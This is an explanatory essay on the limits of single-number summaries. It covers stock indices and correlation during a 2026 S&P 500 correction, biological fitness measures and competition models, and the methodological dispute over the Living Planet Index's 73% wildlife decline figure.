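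By 20 November the S&P 500 had fallen 10% from its peak, the usual definition of a market correction (Nazareth, *S&P 500 falls 10% from record, entering correction as AI trade unravels*, 2026). It closed that day 11.6% below its October record (HeadTopics, *US Stock Market Correction Deepens as S&P 500 Hits 11.6% Decline*, 2026). Four days later it had recovered to 7,201. The S&P 500 fell 0.5% that day, while the Dow rose 0.9% (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 11/24/2026*, 2026).

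The Motley Fool warned in October that a rise driven by so few companies might not last. The November fall fits the warning, but it is a single case, and Kiplinger argues that narrow rallies are the norm and have produced most of the market's historical gains. The October breadth figures did show that nearly half the money in an S&P 500 index fund depended on one industry's prospects, even though the fund held 500 companies.

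Even an equal-weighted index can rise when most of its stocks don't, because, as TradingCenter.it points out, a minority can rise steeply enough to lift the average. Counting risers and fallers shows whether most stocks gained, but not how far each one moved. Weighting companies equally also gives more weight to industries with more listed companies.

### Why correlation matters more than the members' own risk

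The breadth figures come from looking at the members separately. An index's risk also depends on whether they move together. Investors usually measure risk by *volatility*, the standard deviation of returns over a year. If the index gives stock *i* the weight wᵢ, the stock has volatility σᵢ, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between stocks *i* and *j*, then

index variance = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

where the second sum runs over every pair of stocks, and the index's volatility is the square root of the variance. With 500 stocks there are 500 terms in the first sum and 124,750 in the second.

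The formula becomes much simpler if all *n* stocks have the same weight, the same volatility σ and the same correlation ρ with one another. The first sum is then σ²/n and the second is (1 − 1/n)ρσ², so

index variance = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

For 500 stocks with a volatility of 30% each, this gives:

| Correlation between any two stocks | Volatility of the index |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 9.6% |
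| 0.4 | 19.0% |
| 0.8 | 26.8% |

If the correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the index becomes almost three times as volatile even though no company has become riskier. Adding more companies barely reduces the volatility, because diversification removes the movements specific to each company but not the ones they share. At a correlation of 0.1, even an infinite number of stocks would only lower the volatility from 9.6% to 9.5%.

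The level of an index shows none of this because it is a weighted sum of today's prices, calculated without correlations. Two markets could both stand at 7,800 and have members with 30% volatility, but the correlation between members could be 0.1 in one market and 0.8 in the other. If yearly returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, the first market has about a 2% chance of losing at least a fifth of its value in a year, and the second about 23%. A full list of the members' volatilities wouldn't distinguish the two markets either, just as a factory owner can't learn from a list of machine reliabilities whether one power cable feeds all the machines.

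An investor could object that the index's history does reveal its volatility. Anyone can calculate that an index has swung by 2% a day for a month without knowing any correlations. The Cboe Volatility Index, or VIX, also uses option prices to estimate how volatile the S&P 500 will be over the next 30 days. It closed at 35.89 on 20 November, its highest since April 2025.

This objection is right about volatility, but the history of the index doesn't show where the volatility comes from. An index volatility of 26.8% could come from stocks with a volatility of 30% and a correlation of 0.8, or from stocks with a volatility of 84% and a correlation of 0.1. Rising correlation could make the first index only a little more volatile. In the second, the stocks' movements mostly cancel out, and the index would become far more volatile if they began to move together. Similar canceling occurred on a small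 scale on 13 October, when the S&P 500 barely moved because large gains and losses after companies' profit reports offset one another.

Share prices can be correlated even when the companies don't affect each other. Two homebuilders' shares, for example, may fall together because mortgage rates went up. But trouble can also spread from one company to another, as when Microsoft cuts its spending on data centres and Nvidia loses sales. Investors who have borrowed money can spread losses too, by selling sound shares to repay loans after unsound ones have fallen. All these cases can produce the same correlation, so a regulator can't tell from a high figure what caused it.

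### Warning signs around 2008

After the financial crisis of 2008, researchers tried to use correlations to measure *systemic risk*, the danger that losses in one part of the financial system will bring down much of the rest. Mark Kritzman and three colleagues proposed one of the best-known measures, the *absorption ratio*, in *Principal Components as a Measure of Systemic Risk* (2011). It is the fraction of the total variance in a set of returns accounted for by a fixed number of common factors, which are statistical variables that capture movements the returns share.

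In the simplified market above, with 500 equally volatile and equally correlated stocks, the strongest common factor accounts for ρ + (1 − ρ)/500 of the total variance, the same expression as in the formula for the index's variance. This share is about 10% at a correlation of 0.1 and 80% at 0.8. A high ratio means the stocks are behaving almost like one stock, so a shock to some of them is likely to hit them all.

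Kritzman and his colleagues found that the ratio jumped before most of the large falls in American share prices, and that prices fell on average after such jumps. They also found that shares often did well after a jump, and described a jump as close to a necessary condition for a serious fall but not a sufficient one.

Because serious falls are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If 20 months in 1,000 bring a serious fall, a signal that goes off before every serious fall but also in 15% of ordinary months would give 20 correct alarms and 147 false ones in the other 980 months. An investor who sold at every alarm would be right about one time in eight.

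*Econometric Measures of Connectedness and Systemic Risk in the Finance and Insurance Sectors* (Billio et al., 2012) used the monthly returns of banks, brokers, insurers and hedge funds to test whether one institution's past returns helped to predict another's. The four groups had become much more closely connected over the decade before the crisis, and banks transmitted shocks more than the others did. Unlike correlation, this kind of prediction has a direction, but it doesn't prove that one institution's losses caused another's.

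A more basic difficulty is that correlations rise in turbulent times even if the links between markets haven't changed. Suppose one market's return equals another's plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2%. When the other market's return has a standard deviation of 1%, the correlation between them is 0.45. If that standard deviation rises to 4%, the correlation doubles to 0.89, although the link is the same. In *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (2002), Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon corrected for this effect and found almost no increase in the correlations between national markets during the American crash of 1987, the Mexican crisis of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997. A correlation-based alarm may therefore go off because prices are already swinging, which traders can see without it.

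*Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy* (Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt, 2016) tested how well each of 19 measures of systemic risk would have predicted bad shocks to industrial production and other parts of the economy. Few did well alone, but indices that combined them did better. Combining many measurements into one number can therefore help when they are noisy signs of the same danger and the builder chooses the weights by testing predictions.

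### Whether index funds change what the index measures

A stock index might partly reflect how many people invest in it. *Index funds* hold the members of an index in the same proportions as the index, so money that flows into them buys every member at once, and that buying may move prices.

A value-weighted fund doesn't have to buy more of a share because its price has gone up. If a fund owns 1% of each of the three invented firms, its holdings in Firms A, B and C are worth $8 billion, $1 billion and $1 billion at the start of the day, and $8.8 billion, $0.9 billion and $0.9 billion at the end. It still owns 1% of each and has no reason to trade. An equal-weighted fund does have to trade. At its next reset, it sells some of Firm A and buys more of B and C, which if anything works against the day's price movements.

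Value-weighted funds have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index. Andrei Shleifer found in *Do Demand Curves for Stocks Slope Down?* (1986) that shares rose by almost 3% when S&P announced that they would join the S&P 500, and that the gain didn't quickly disappear. Joining an index doesn't improve a company's products, so he took this as evidence that buying by funds had raised the price. But investors may instead have read S&P's choice as a sign that the company was sound.

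*The Disappearing Index Effect*, by Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon, reports that the average gain for a stock joining the S&P 500 fell from more than 7% in the 1990s to less than 1% in the 2010s. If fund purchases caused the gain, it should have grown, because index funds' share of the market rose steeply over the same period. One reason for the fall is that many newcomers move up from an index of medium-sized companies, so funds tracking that index sell while funds tracking the S&P 500 buy. Traders have also become better at predicting which companies will join and at supplying the shares that funds need.

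New money flowing into index funds may have a larger effect than changes in the index's membership. *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms*, by Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng, argues that this money raises the share prices of the largest companies most, particularly those already overpriced. An investor who thinks such a company is too expensive can bet against it, but the bet becomes riskier as the company grows, so fewer people are willing to make it. The paper also reports that the largest companies in the S&P 500 rose the most after money flowed into funds tracking the index. If this is right, index funds contributed to the concentration of 2026, though the enormous growth in AI companies' profits is an obvious alternative explanation.

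Index funds may also affect volatility and correlation. *Do ETFs Increase Volatility?* (2018), by Itzhak Ben-David, Francesco Franzoni and Rabih Moussawi, studied exchange-traded funds, most of which track an index and all of which investors can trade throughout the day. It found that shares were more volatile when these funds owned more of them. To check that the funds hadn't simply picked volatile shares, the paper compared companies just on either side of the boundary between two indices. The side a company lands on changes how much of it the funds own, for reasons that have little to do with the company.

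The correlation between the two versions of the S&P 500 dropped a lot in the 2020s, according to Nicholas Colas of the research firm DataTrek, quoted in Kiplinger. Index funds were still growing then, and their trading of whole baskets of shares might be expected to make all shares move alike, but other forces, such as the boom in AI, were evidently stronger. The evidence supports the view that index funds have some influence on individual prices, and possibly on the largest companies, but doesn't show that they determine the level of the market.

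### What investors as a group earned

Value weighting is the only one of these methods that measures the return on all investors' money combined, even though the breadth figures make it look like a mistake. Every share has an owner, so when the three invented firms go from $1,000 billion to $1,060 billion, their owners together gain 6%. If some of them gained more than 6%, others must have gained less. William Sharpe used this reasoning in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) to show that investors who try to beat the market must on average earn the market's return before costs, and less than that after costs.

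Equal weighting cannot describe investors as a group, because they cannot all hold an equal-weighted portfolio. That would require $333 billion of shares in Firm B, and only $100 billion exist. The median stock's return is even further from what investors earned. In research quoted by Kiplinger, the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder found that the best 4% of listed companies account for the entire net gain of the American stock market since 1926, while the others together did no better than short-term government debt. An index that ignored the size of the winners would have missed most of the wealth shareholders gained.

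A company's share of a market gain can be misleading, because losses elsewhere reduce the total. Firm A's owners gained $80 billion on a day when the total gain was $60 billion, so Firm A accounts for 133% of it. Kobeissi's estimate that ten technology stocks produced 70% of the S&P 500's returns likewise depends on the other stocks' losses as well as the ten's gains. It doesn't mean that the remaining companies were worth 30% of the market.

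The defence holds exactly for a single day, but over longer periods it needs two corrections. The usual S&P 500 figure leaves out dividends, which are part of what shareholders earn. It also ignores when people invest. Suppose an index rises by 50% in one year and falls by 20% in the next. Investors hold $100 billion of shares at the start and buy another $850 billion of newly issued shares at the peak, which brings their holdings to $1,000 billion. After the fall, those shares are worth $800 billion. The investors have lost $150 billion of the $950 billion they put in, even though the index is 20% higher than when it started.

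## Why biological fitness is not one fixed number

Evolutionary biologists can measure any organism's success in offspring, much as a stock index measures everything in money. But the resulting number, the organism's fitness, depends on how far into the future they count, which other genes the organism carries and which competitors it meets.

### Expected offspring

An organism's fitness can't be defined as the number of offspring it actually has. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it breeds, the other leaves more offspring without being any better suited to its surroundings. The definition would also make the claim that the fittest leave the most offspring circular, so the claim would explain nothing. In the late 1970s, several philosophers of biology therefore proposed that fitness is a *propensity*, a probabilistic tendency to survive and reproduce. A fit organism can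 fail to reproduce, just as a fragile glass can survive a fall.

The usual way to express this propensity as a number is to multiply each possible number of offspring by its probability and add the results. *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, an article forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*, gives the example of a wildebeest with a 30% chance of no offspring, 20% of one, 30% of two and 20% of three. Its fitness is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

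In *Taming fitness*, Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020) argue that no single number can both explain an organism's success and predict it in general. They begin with a fair die and one loaded to land only on 1 and 6, equally often. Both average 3.5, so the average can't show whether a die is fair. The average would show whether a coin scored 0 or 1 is fair, because a coin has only two outcomes, but an organism can have many different numbers of offspring.

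Variation in the number of offspring can determine whether a family line survives, even when the average is the same. Suppose that organisms of one type always have one offspring, while those of another have none or two with equal probability. Both types average one, but a line of the first type never dies out, while a line of the second has a 50% chance of ending after one generation and about a 70% chance of ending within three.

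The average number of offspring also doesn't show whether organisms have good and bad luck together. Suppose plants of one type always leave two offspring, and plants of another leave one or three with equal probability, so both types average two. If each plant's result is independent of the others', a large population of the second type roughly doubles every generation, like the first. But if the weather gives all plants of the second type one offspring in a bad year and three in a good year, their population only triples over one good and one bad year, while the first type's quadruples. After five good and five bad years, one plant of the first type has 1,024 descendants and one of the second has 243.

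Biologists therefore use the geometric mean when luck is shared, which is about 1.73 for the second type. *Much Ado About ‘N’othing* argues that variance then has no effect of its own on fitness. Plants that leave one or four offspring have a geometric mean of two, and over many years their numbers typically grow as fast as those of plants that always leave two. This argument works well for long-run growth, but the risk of extinction still depends on the spread, and biologists have to know whether luck is shared before they choose which mean to use.

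### Environments that change for good

Averaging over environments causes a further problem, which Doulcier and his colleagues explain with a game. A player tosses one of two coins and gets a point for each head. The red coin almost always lands heads, and the blue one almost always lands tails. If the player rolls a die before every toss to decide which coin to use, the score averages half a point per toss in the long run. The same is true if the player keeps one coin until the die shows a six and then switches to the other, because both coins continue to be used. But if the player rolls the die only once, at the start, the player scores on nearly every toss or on almost none. The expected score is still half a point per toss, but no long game ends near that average.

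The coins stand for forests and the players for peppered moths, which may be dark or light. Birds eat the moths that stand out against the bark. If soot from a new factory permanently darkens the trees, a light moth's past success on pale bark no longer helps predict how well it will survive, and including those past results in the average makes the prediction worse.

A biologist could average fitness over a period long enough for factories to open and close many times. That average would predict long-run growth whatever the state of the forest today, but it would not distinguish dark moths from light ones, because mutation gives each type descendants of both colours. Suppose 1% of offspring switch colour in each generation, in either direction. Ignoring selection, about 57% of a dark moth's descendants are dark after 100 generations, and almost exactly half after 1,000. In the long run,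 the lines descended from dark and light moths grow at the same rate.

Organisms also change their own environments. Weeds that colonise a cleared forest help to form soil, which lets ferns return, so a fair comparison of weeds and ferns has to cover both clearing and regrowth. Doulcier and colleagues give cyanobacteria as an extreme example. These microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago. Comparing them with mammals would require a period over which even that change was reversible, and over such a period every organism would have the same fitness.

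They still treat fitness as a real propensity that helps to cause evolution, and accept the expected value as a summary if the environments recur and the period is too short for mutation to blur the differences between types. They recommend *adaptive dynamics*, a family of methods that calculate whether a rare new type would spread among the existing ones. The result, *invasion fitness*, applies to one invasion at a time and has to be recalculated once a newcomer has changed the population. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, similarly defends fitness as a propensity relative to a particular environment, population and number of generations.

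### The case for a long-run number

Pence and Ramsey (2013) had already made the most ambitious defence of a general number before these arguments appeared, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*. They were answering critics who had found cases in which the expected number of offspring is a poor measure of fitness. Some fruit flies, for example, carry a mutation that leaves them with a normal number of offspring, all of them sterile. Early breeding is another case, since an organism that has two offspring at the age of five will soon have more descendants than one that has two at ten.

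Pence and Ramsey replace the count of offspring with a long-run growth rate:

F = exp[ lim (1/t) × E(ln N(t)) ], as t goes to infinity

N(t) is the number of descendants alive at time t, and E is the average over all the ways the organism's line might develop, weighted by their probabilities. The formula averages the logarithms of the possible numbers of descendants, divides by t, and takes the limit as t grows. The exponential then converts this limit into a growth factor. For the plants whose luck depends on the weather, F is 1.73 per generation. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula reduces to expected offspring, which is why the older measure often works.

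Pence and Ramsey acknowledge that the formula assumes that crowding doesn't affect growth, that population sizes don't vary chaotically and that the same random process operates throughout. A forest that darkens permanently breaks the last assumption. They refer readers to adaptive dynamics for the more general mathematics.

Mutation is a problem for F even when the assumptions hold. If one moth's descendants always outnumber another's by two to one, both moths have the same F, because the difference between the logarithms stays at ln 2 and approaches zero when divided by ever longer times. Pence and Ramsey considered the related objection that distant descendants hardly resemble their ancestors, and replied that an individual's fitness depends on how many descendants it has, however distantly related. This makes F a consistent measure, but it doesn't help a biologist tell which moth has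 the advantage now.

### Fitter without growing faster

If selection keeps favouring fitter organisms, and fitness means growth, populations should grow much faster today than in the Triassic. Nobody believes that they do. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, explains why with a new strain that is 70% fitter than its ancestor. Each strain starts with a million organisms, and any of these results fits the description:

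| | Ancestor | New strain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow | 2,000,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,400,000 |
| Only the new strain grows | 1,000,000 | 1,700,000 | 2,700,000 |
| There is room for two million | 740,740 | 1,259,260 | 2,000,000 |

In every row, the new strain multiplies 1.7 times as much as the ancestor. In the last row, the total population stays constant, so once the ancestor has died out, each remaining organism on average only replaces itself. An observer arriving then would measure a fitness of 1 instead of 1.7, because there would be no ancestor left to compare against.

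In an experiment that has followed the bacterium *Escherichia coli* for more than 70,000 generations, evolved bacteria generally outnumber their ancestors when the two share a flask. When grown separately, they produce fewer but larger cells than their ancestors. Kokko concludes that population fitness has no unambiguous measure.

### When one gene changes another's effect

Even in a constant environment, a gene variant may have no fixed value of its own. Suppose two genes each have an ordinary form and a variant, A in one gene and B in the other, and every organism carries one copy of each gene. The fitness of the four combinations is:

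| | Without B | With B | Effect of adding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| **With A** | 0.9 | 1.2 | +0.3 |
| **Effect of adding A** | −0.1 | +0.3 | |

Variant A is harmful without B and beneficial with it. If the two effects were additive, an organism with both variants would have a fitness of 0.8. Its actual fitness is 1.2, so the interaction contributes 0.4. Geneticists call this kind of interaction *epistasis*.

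The average effect of A depends on how common B is. If a fraction *q* of the population carries B, and carriers of A are as likely as anyone else to have it, the average effect of A is −0.1 + 0.4*q*. A lowers fitness by 0.06 on average when 10% of organisms carry B and raises it by 0.1 when half do, with the sign changing at 25%. In a population that has neither variant, selection tends to remove each one as it appears, even though the two together would be the best combination.

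Each complete combination of gene forms still has a definite fitness, and for two genes the table is the best summary. But if each gene has two forms, the number of combinations doubles with every additional gene, so a table for 20 genes needs more than a million entries.

Fitness can change with the environment. *Deconstructing empirical fitness seascapes across scales of granularity* (Manivannan and Ogbunugafor, 2026) compares 12 sets of measurements, each covering every combination of a few mutations in at least two environments. One set contains all 16 combinations of four drug-resistance mutations in a malaria parasite, at ten concentrations of the drug pyrimethamine. Across the 12 sets, the effects of mutations and the interactions between them changed appreciably with the environment, in ways specific to each system. Some sets measure a substitute for fitness, such as the amount of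 a protein, so they are weaker evidence about reproduction.

### Species that come back

Whole species can also alter one another's prospects, by eating the same food. Tikhonov and Monasson (2017), in *Innovation rather than improvement*, built a mathematical model of this kind of competition. It works as follows:

1. A habitat receives a steady supply of N resources, which might be N kinds of sugar for bacteria.
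2. Each species can use some of the resources and not others. It also has a cost, the total intake an individual needs to survive.
3. The availability of a resource is its supply divided by the total demand from all the species that use it.
4. A species grows if the availabilities of its resources add up to more than its cost, and shrinks if they add up to less.
5. When the populations have settled, a new species with a random diet and cost arrives, and the populations settle again.

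In one example, two sugars are each supplied at a rate of 1. Species P eats only the first sugar and species Q only the second, and both species have a cost of 1. Species R then arrives, which eats both sugars and has a cost of 1.6. Species S arrives last, eats only the second sugar and has a cost of 0.5.

| | First sugar available | Second sugar available | Species present |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0 | 1.0 | P and Q |
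| After R arrives | 0.8 | 0.8 | R |
| After S arrives | 1.0 | 0.5 | P and S |

R drives out both P and Q by lowering each sugar to 0.8, less than either specialist needs. Then S eats so much of the second sugar that R declines. R's decline leaves more of the first sugar, so P returns. R now gets only 1.5 in total from the two sugars and dies out. P's diet and the amount of sugar it needs stay the same throughout.

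Tikhonov and Monasson contrast their model with a simpler one, in which every species has a single fitness value and the best N species found so far survive. A species that drops out of the simpler model never returns, but outcompeted species routinely came back in a simulation of the full model with 15 resources. If fitness in the example means a low cost per sugar, the simpler model keeps the two species with the lowest costs, S (0.5) and R (0.8). In the full model, S and P survive, even though P has a higher cost per sugar than R.

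They also calculated how much a low cost matters as the number of resources grows. They filled a habitat with ten species per resource, all with random diets and a cost of 1, and asked how high a newcomer's cost could be while still giving it a 90% chance of being *viable*, meaning able to invade under at least some mix of supplies. The limit was 1.00008 with two resources and 1.25 with 20. With many resources, a less efficient newcomer can still invade by combining them in a way that no resident does. However, a viable newcomer may still fail under the supplies that actually exist.

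The model simplifies nature in several ways. Newcomers are random, whereas real species usually descend from similar ones, and each arrives only after the community has settled. In the evolutionary simulations, species that use the same number of resources have nearly the same cost. Species can return only because the model never removes them for good. Tikhonov and Monasson suppose that they survive elsewhere or as spores. A species that has truly died out cannot come back, so the simulations don't show how often returns happen in nature.

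In this model, one number does fall with every successful invasion, but it describes the whole community rather than any one species. It is the sum, over all resources, of each resource's supply multiplied by the logarithm of its availability. In the example, it falls from 0 to −0.45 and then to −0.69. A single number can therefore describe the direction in which the community is changing, even though no ranking of the species predicts which of them will be present.

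### Muir's hens

Such effects matter to egg farmers because a hen that bullies her cage-mates may lay more eggs herself while the cage as a whole produces fewer. Suppose a peaceful hen lays 250 eggs a year, and an aggressive one lays 270 but reduces each cage-mate's output by 60. In a cage of four with one aggressive hen, she lays 270 and the others lay 190 each, so a farmer who breeds from the best layer chooses her. In any mixed cage, each aggressive hen lays 80 more eggs than each peaceful one. But four aggressive hens lay only 90 each, a total of 360, while four peaceful hens lay 1,000.

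In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, housed the daughters of each cock together, then either bred from the whole group or rejected it. For comparison, he kept a line of unselected hens in individual cages.

Yearly mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third. In the fourth, it was similar to the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone. Over the experiment, average survival rose from 169 to 348 days of the year, and the number of eggs per hen originally housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the increase in eggs came from hens living longer, since the rate of laying rose by less than a third, from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hen-days.

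Breeding may not explain all of such a steep fall in mortality in one generation, because conditions can differ from year to year. Muir also didn't breed a comparison line by selecting individual hens in the same cages, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better selection by cage was. And because cage-mates were related, the method can also be described as selection between families. Even so, the result is strong evidence that breeders should measure the output of the group in which the animals interact. A cage's output is still a single number, but it includes the harm that hens do to one another, which an individual hen's egg count leaves out.

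### Competitors that beat each other in a circle

The resource model rules out cycles like the one in rock, paper, scissors, but some real organisms compete this way. *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors* (2002), by Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues, describes three such strains of *E. coli*. One strain is immune to a poison it makes, which kills the second, sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the third, resistant strain, because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrows the poisoner, because making the poison slows growth further.

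All three strains, one toxin-producing, one resistant and one sensitive, persisted throughout the experiment on a solid surface, where bacteria compete only with their neighbours. In shaken flasks, where they all mixed, the sensitive strain soon disappeared and the resistant strain then displaced the toxin-producing one. The strains were the same in both settings, so the outcome depended on how the bacteria were arranged.

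No rating can predict the winners in such a cycle. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, then A's rating would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's, which would make A's rating higher than itself. The Elo system used in chess has the same limitation because it estimates the chance of winning from the difference between two ratings.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), David Balduzzi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind split game results into a ranked part and a cyclic part to find out how much of the results a rating can capture. They first take the logarithm of the odds in each match. A player's rating is its average log-odds against all players, counting a match against itself as zero. The ranked part of a match is the difference between the two players' ratings, and the cyclic part is the rest of the log-odds.

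Suppose A beats B and B beats C at odds of 16 to 1, while C beats A at 2 to 1. With logarithms to base 2, the ratings are (4 − 1 + 0)/3 = 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

| Match | Odds for the first player | Log-odds | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 16 to 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B against C | 16 to 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C against A | 2 to 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

Based on the ratings alone, A should beat C at odds of 4 to 1, but C wins two matches out of three. If the ranked part were zero, each player would beat one opponent at odds of 8 to 1 and lose to the other at the same odds. All three would have a rating of 0, so the ratings would predict an even contest in every match.

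The ratings also depend on who takes part. If a second copy of C joins that purely cyclic contest, B's rating rises to 0.75 because B now has two opponents it usually beats. A's rating falls to −0.75, although no player has become stronger or weaker.

To predict cyclic results, Balduzzi and his colleagues give each player two numbers, *a* and *b*, in addition to a rating. The predicted log-odds of player 1 beating player 2 are player 1's rating minus player 2's, plus *a*₁*b*₂ − *b*₁*a*₂. With *a* and *b* as coordinates, the players in a pure cycle are evenly spaced around a circle, and each beats the next. More complicated patterns need more pairs of numbers.

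## Ecosystem averages, species interactions and tipping points

Rating each strain of bacteria separately does not indicate whether the strains can live together. Conservationists face a similar problem on a larger scale. They often want to know how a whole ecosystem is doing and whether it will last, but most of their data are counts of one species in one place.

### How the Living Planet Index works

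The Living Planet Index is the best-known score for the world's wildlife. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL) calculates it, and the conservation group WWF publishes it every two years. The index tracks *populations*, which are groups of animals of one species that researchers count repeatedly in one place. According to The Indian Express' *Average 73% decline in wildlife population sizes between 1970 and 2022* (2026), the latest edition covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species, and these populations shrank by an average of 73% from 1970 to 2022.

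Deinet, Marconi and colleagues (2024), in *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*, describe how they calculated the previous edition. The main steps are:

1. Divide each population's size by its size the year before, and take the logarithm of the result.
2. Average these logarithms over the populations of each species, then over the species in each group, such as birds, and finally over groups, regions and habitats.
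3. Convert the average logarithm back into an ordinary growth factor.
4. Multiply the previous year's index by this factor, starting from 1 in 1970.

Averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, which doesn't depend on units, so the compilers can combine a count of nests with a count of fish per square kilometre. They also cap any one-year change at a tenfold rise or fall.

Suppose an average gives equal weight to ten populations of different species, each starting with 100 animals. Nine populations stay the same, while the tenth falls by 99% over two years.

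| | Start | After one year | After two years | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine populations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Tenth population | 100 | 10 | 1 | −99% |
| All animals | 1,000 | 910 | 901 | −9.9% |
| Index | 1 | 0.794 | 0.631 | −37% |

In each year, nine of the logarithms (to base 10) are 0 and one is −1, so the average is −0.1, which converts to a factor of 0.794. The index ends 37% lower, although only 9.9% of the animals are gone. It would also fall by 37% if every population lost 37% of its animals, but the total loss would then be 369 animals instead of 99. If the tenth population had started with 10,000 animals, the index would still fall by 37%, but 91% of all the animals would be gone.

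In *The Living Planet Index does not measure abundance*, Puurtinen, Elo and Kotiaho (2022) give an example of two populations of 100 animals each. One grows to 190 and the other shrinks to 10, so the total is still 200, but the index falls by 56%. They conclude that anyone who reads the index as a count of animals will tend to overestimate the loss.

However, a headcount can hide the loss of a species. If one species doubles while an equally numerous one dies out, the total stays the same, but few conservationists would call that stable. The geometric mean gives a rare frog's decline the same weight as an equal proportional decline in a common frog, which makes sense if the aim is to keep species alive.

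So the 73% doesn't mean that the world has lost 73% of its wild animals or that 73% of species are in decline. About half of the populations are stable or growing, according to Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026). The 2024 edition also reported 73%, for 1970 to 2020, but that doesn't show that wildlife held steady for the next two years, because each edition uses a different set of populations. Deinet and colleagues advise against comparing results across editions.

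### The dispute over the size of the decline

In the example with ten populations, a single collapse accounts for the whole fall in the index. Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, found a similar effect in the real data. In the earlier set of 14,700 populations they used, the average decline was more than 50%. When they left out the 354 populations with the steepest declines, 2.4% of the total, the decline turned into slight growth. Leaving out the same share of the fastest-growing populations instead deepened the decline to 71%.

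They then built a statistical model to separate extreme trends from typical ones. About 1% of populations were in clusters of extreme decline, which lost around 98% of their animals per year, and 0.4% were in clusters of extreme growth. The other 98.6% had almost no overall trend, with a loss of about 1.7% over 50 years. Trends within this group also varied widely. In the Indo-Pacific region, land birds, freshwater birds and freshwater mammals were declining strongly, and the decline was spread across most of their populations.

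Removing only the worst cases raises any average, so the first result shows that the index is sensitive to them, not that the decline is imaginary. When Deinet and colleagues cut the most extreme 10% of trends from both ends of the 2024 data, the decline shrank from 73% to 61%. *Do not downplay biodiversity loss* (Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues, 2022) also objected to the statistical model, arguing that it would fail to detect global warming in temperature records.

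The weights matter at least as much as the extremes. Researchers count wildlife most often in Europe and North America, so the compilers give more weight to groups and regions with many species, such as tropical amphibians. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) reports a decline from 1970 to 2012 of 20% without these weights and 58% with them. The weights bring the index closer to the trend for the average vertebrate species, but they also give a small number of tropical populations a lot of influence.

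*Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, *Nature Communications*, 2024) identifies three further problems. One is that the growth rate from or to a population of zero has no logarithm. The compilers therefore add 1% of the population's average size to every count in a record that contains a zero, which turns a disappearance into a fall of about 99%. Researchers rarely start counting where there are no animals, so zeros appear more often at the end of a record than at the beginning and add more falls than rises to the index. Without the zeros, the index ended at 51.9% of its 1970 level instead of 32.7%.

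Records with very few counts also pull the index down. If a stable population has three animals, one record might show three and then five, and another three and then one. Both second counts are off by two animals, but the geometric mean of 5/3 and 1/3 is about 0.75, a decline of 25%.

Third, each year's index builds on the previous year's, so an early fall lowers all later values. Toszogyova and her colleagues found that removing four records of a single viper population, from 1974 to 1977, changed the index for land animals in Europe, northern Asia and North Africa from a 17% decline to a 72% increase.

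The index's compilers responded in a preprint. McRae, Marconi and colleagues, in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*, agree that zeros matter but keep them, because some zeros record real local extinctions. They note that the critics had switched off the cap on yearly changes, which made the corrections look larger, and that the official index has excluded the viper population since 2020. They also recalculated the index from later starting dates:

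| Starting year | Index in 2020 (start = 1) | Average decline per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.277 | 2.5% |
| 1980 | 0.337 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 0.429 | 2.8% |
| 2000 | 0.598 | 2.5% |

The yearly decline is about the same in every row, so the sparse data from the 1970s can't be producing it.

Their strongest point is that the critics removed far more data from some regions than from others. Excluding the zeros and every record with fewer than five counts eliminates 79% of the land populations in Central and South America, but only 18% of those in Europe and northern Asia. The corrected index therefore depends more on places where wildlife has declined less. Weighting the tropics more heavily doesn't fully solve this, because the few remaining records may not be typical.

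Nobody has a complete count of the world's vertebrates to check either version against. allAfrica's *Wildlife Populations Have Declined 73% Since 1970* (2026) explains that the monitored populations are not a random sample. Many of them live in nature reserves, which would make the index too optimistic, but researchers may also be more likely to count threatened or heavily fished species, which would bias it the other way. Toszogyova and her colleagues say that a milder corrected figure doesn't mean wildlife is doing better. The exact figure of 73% is therefore much less certain than the claim that many vertebrate populations, particularly in the tropics, have fallen steeply.

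### What the index does well

The index is better at showing broad, slow change than at measuring its exact size. In the 2026 edition, freshwater populations declined the most, by 85%, compared with 69% on land and 59% at sea, according to Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026). They also had the largest decline in the 2024 edition, which used different data. The general direction matches assessments by the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which don't use the Living Planet method and show extinction risk rising for mammals, birds and amphibians.

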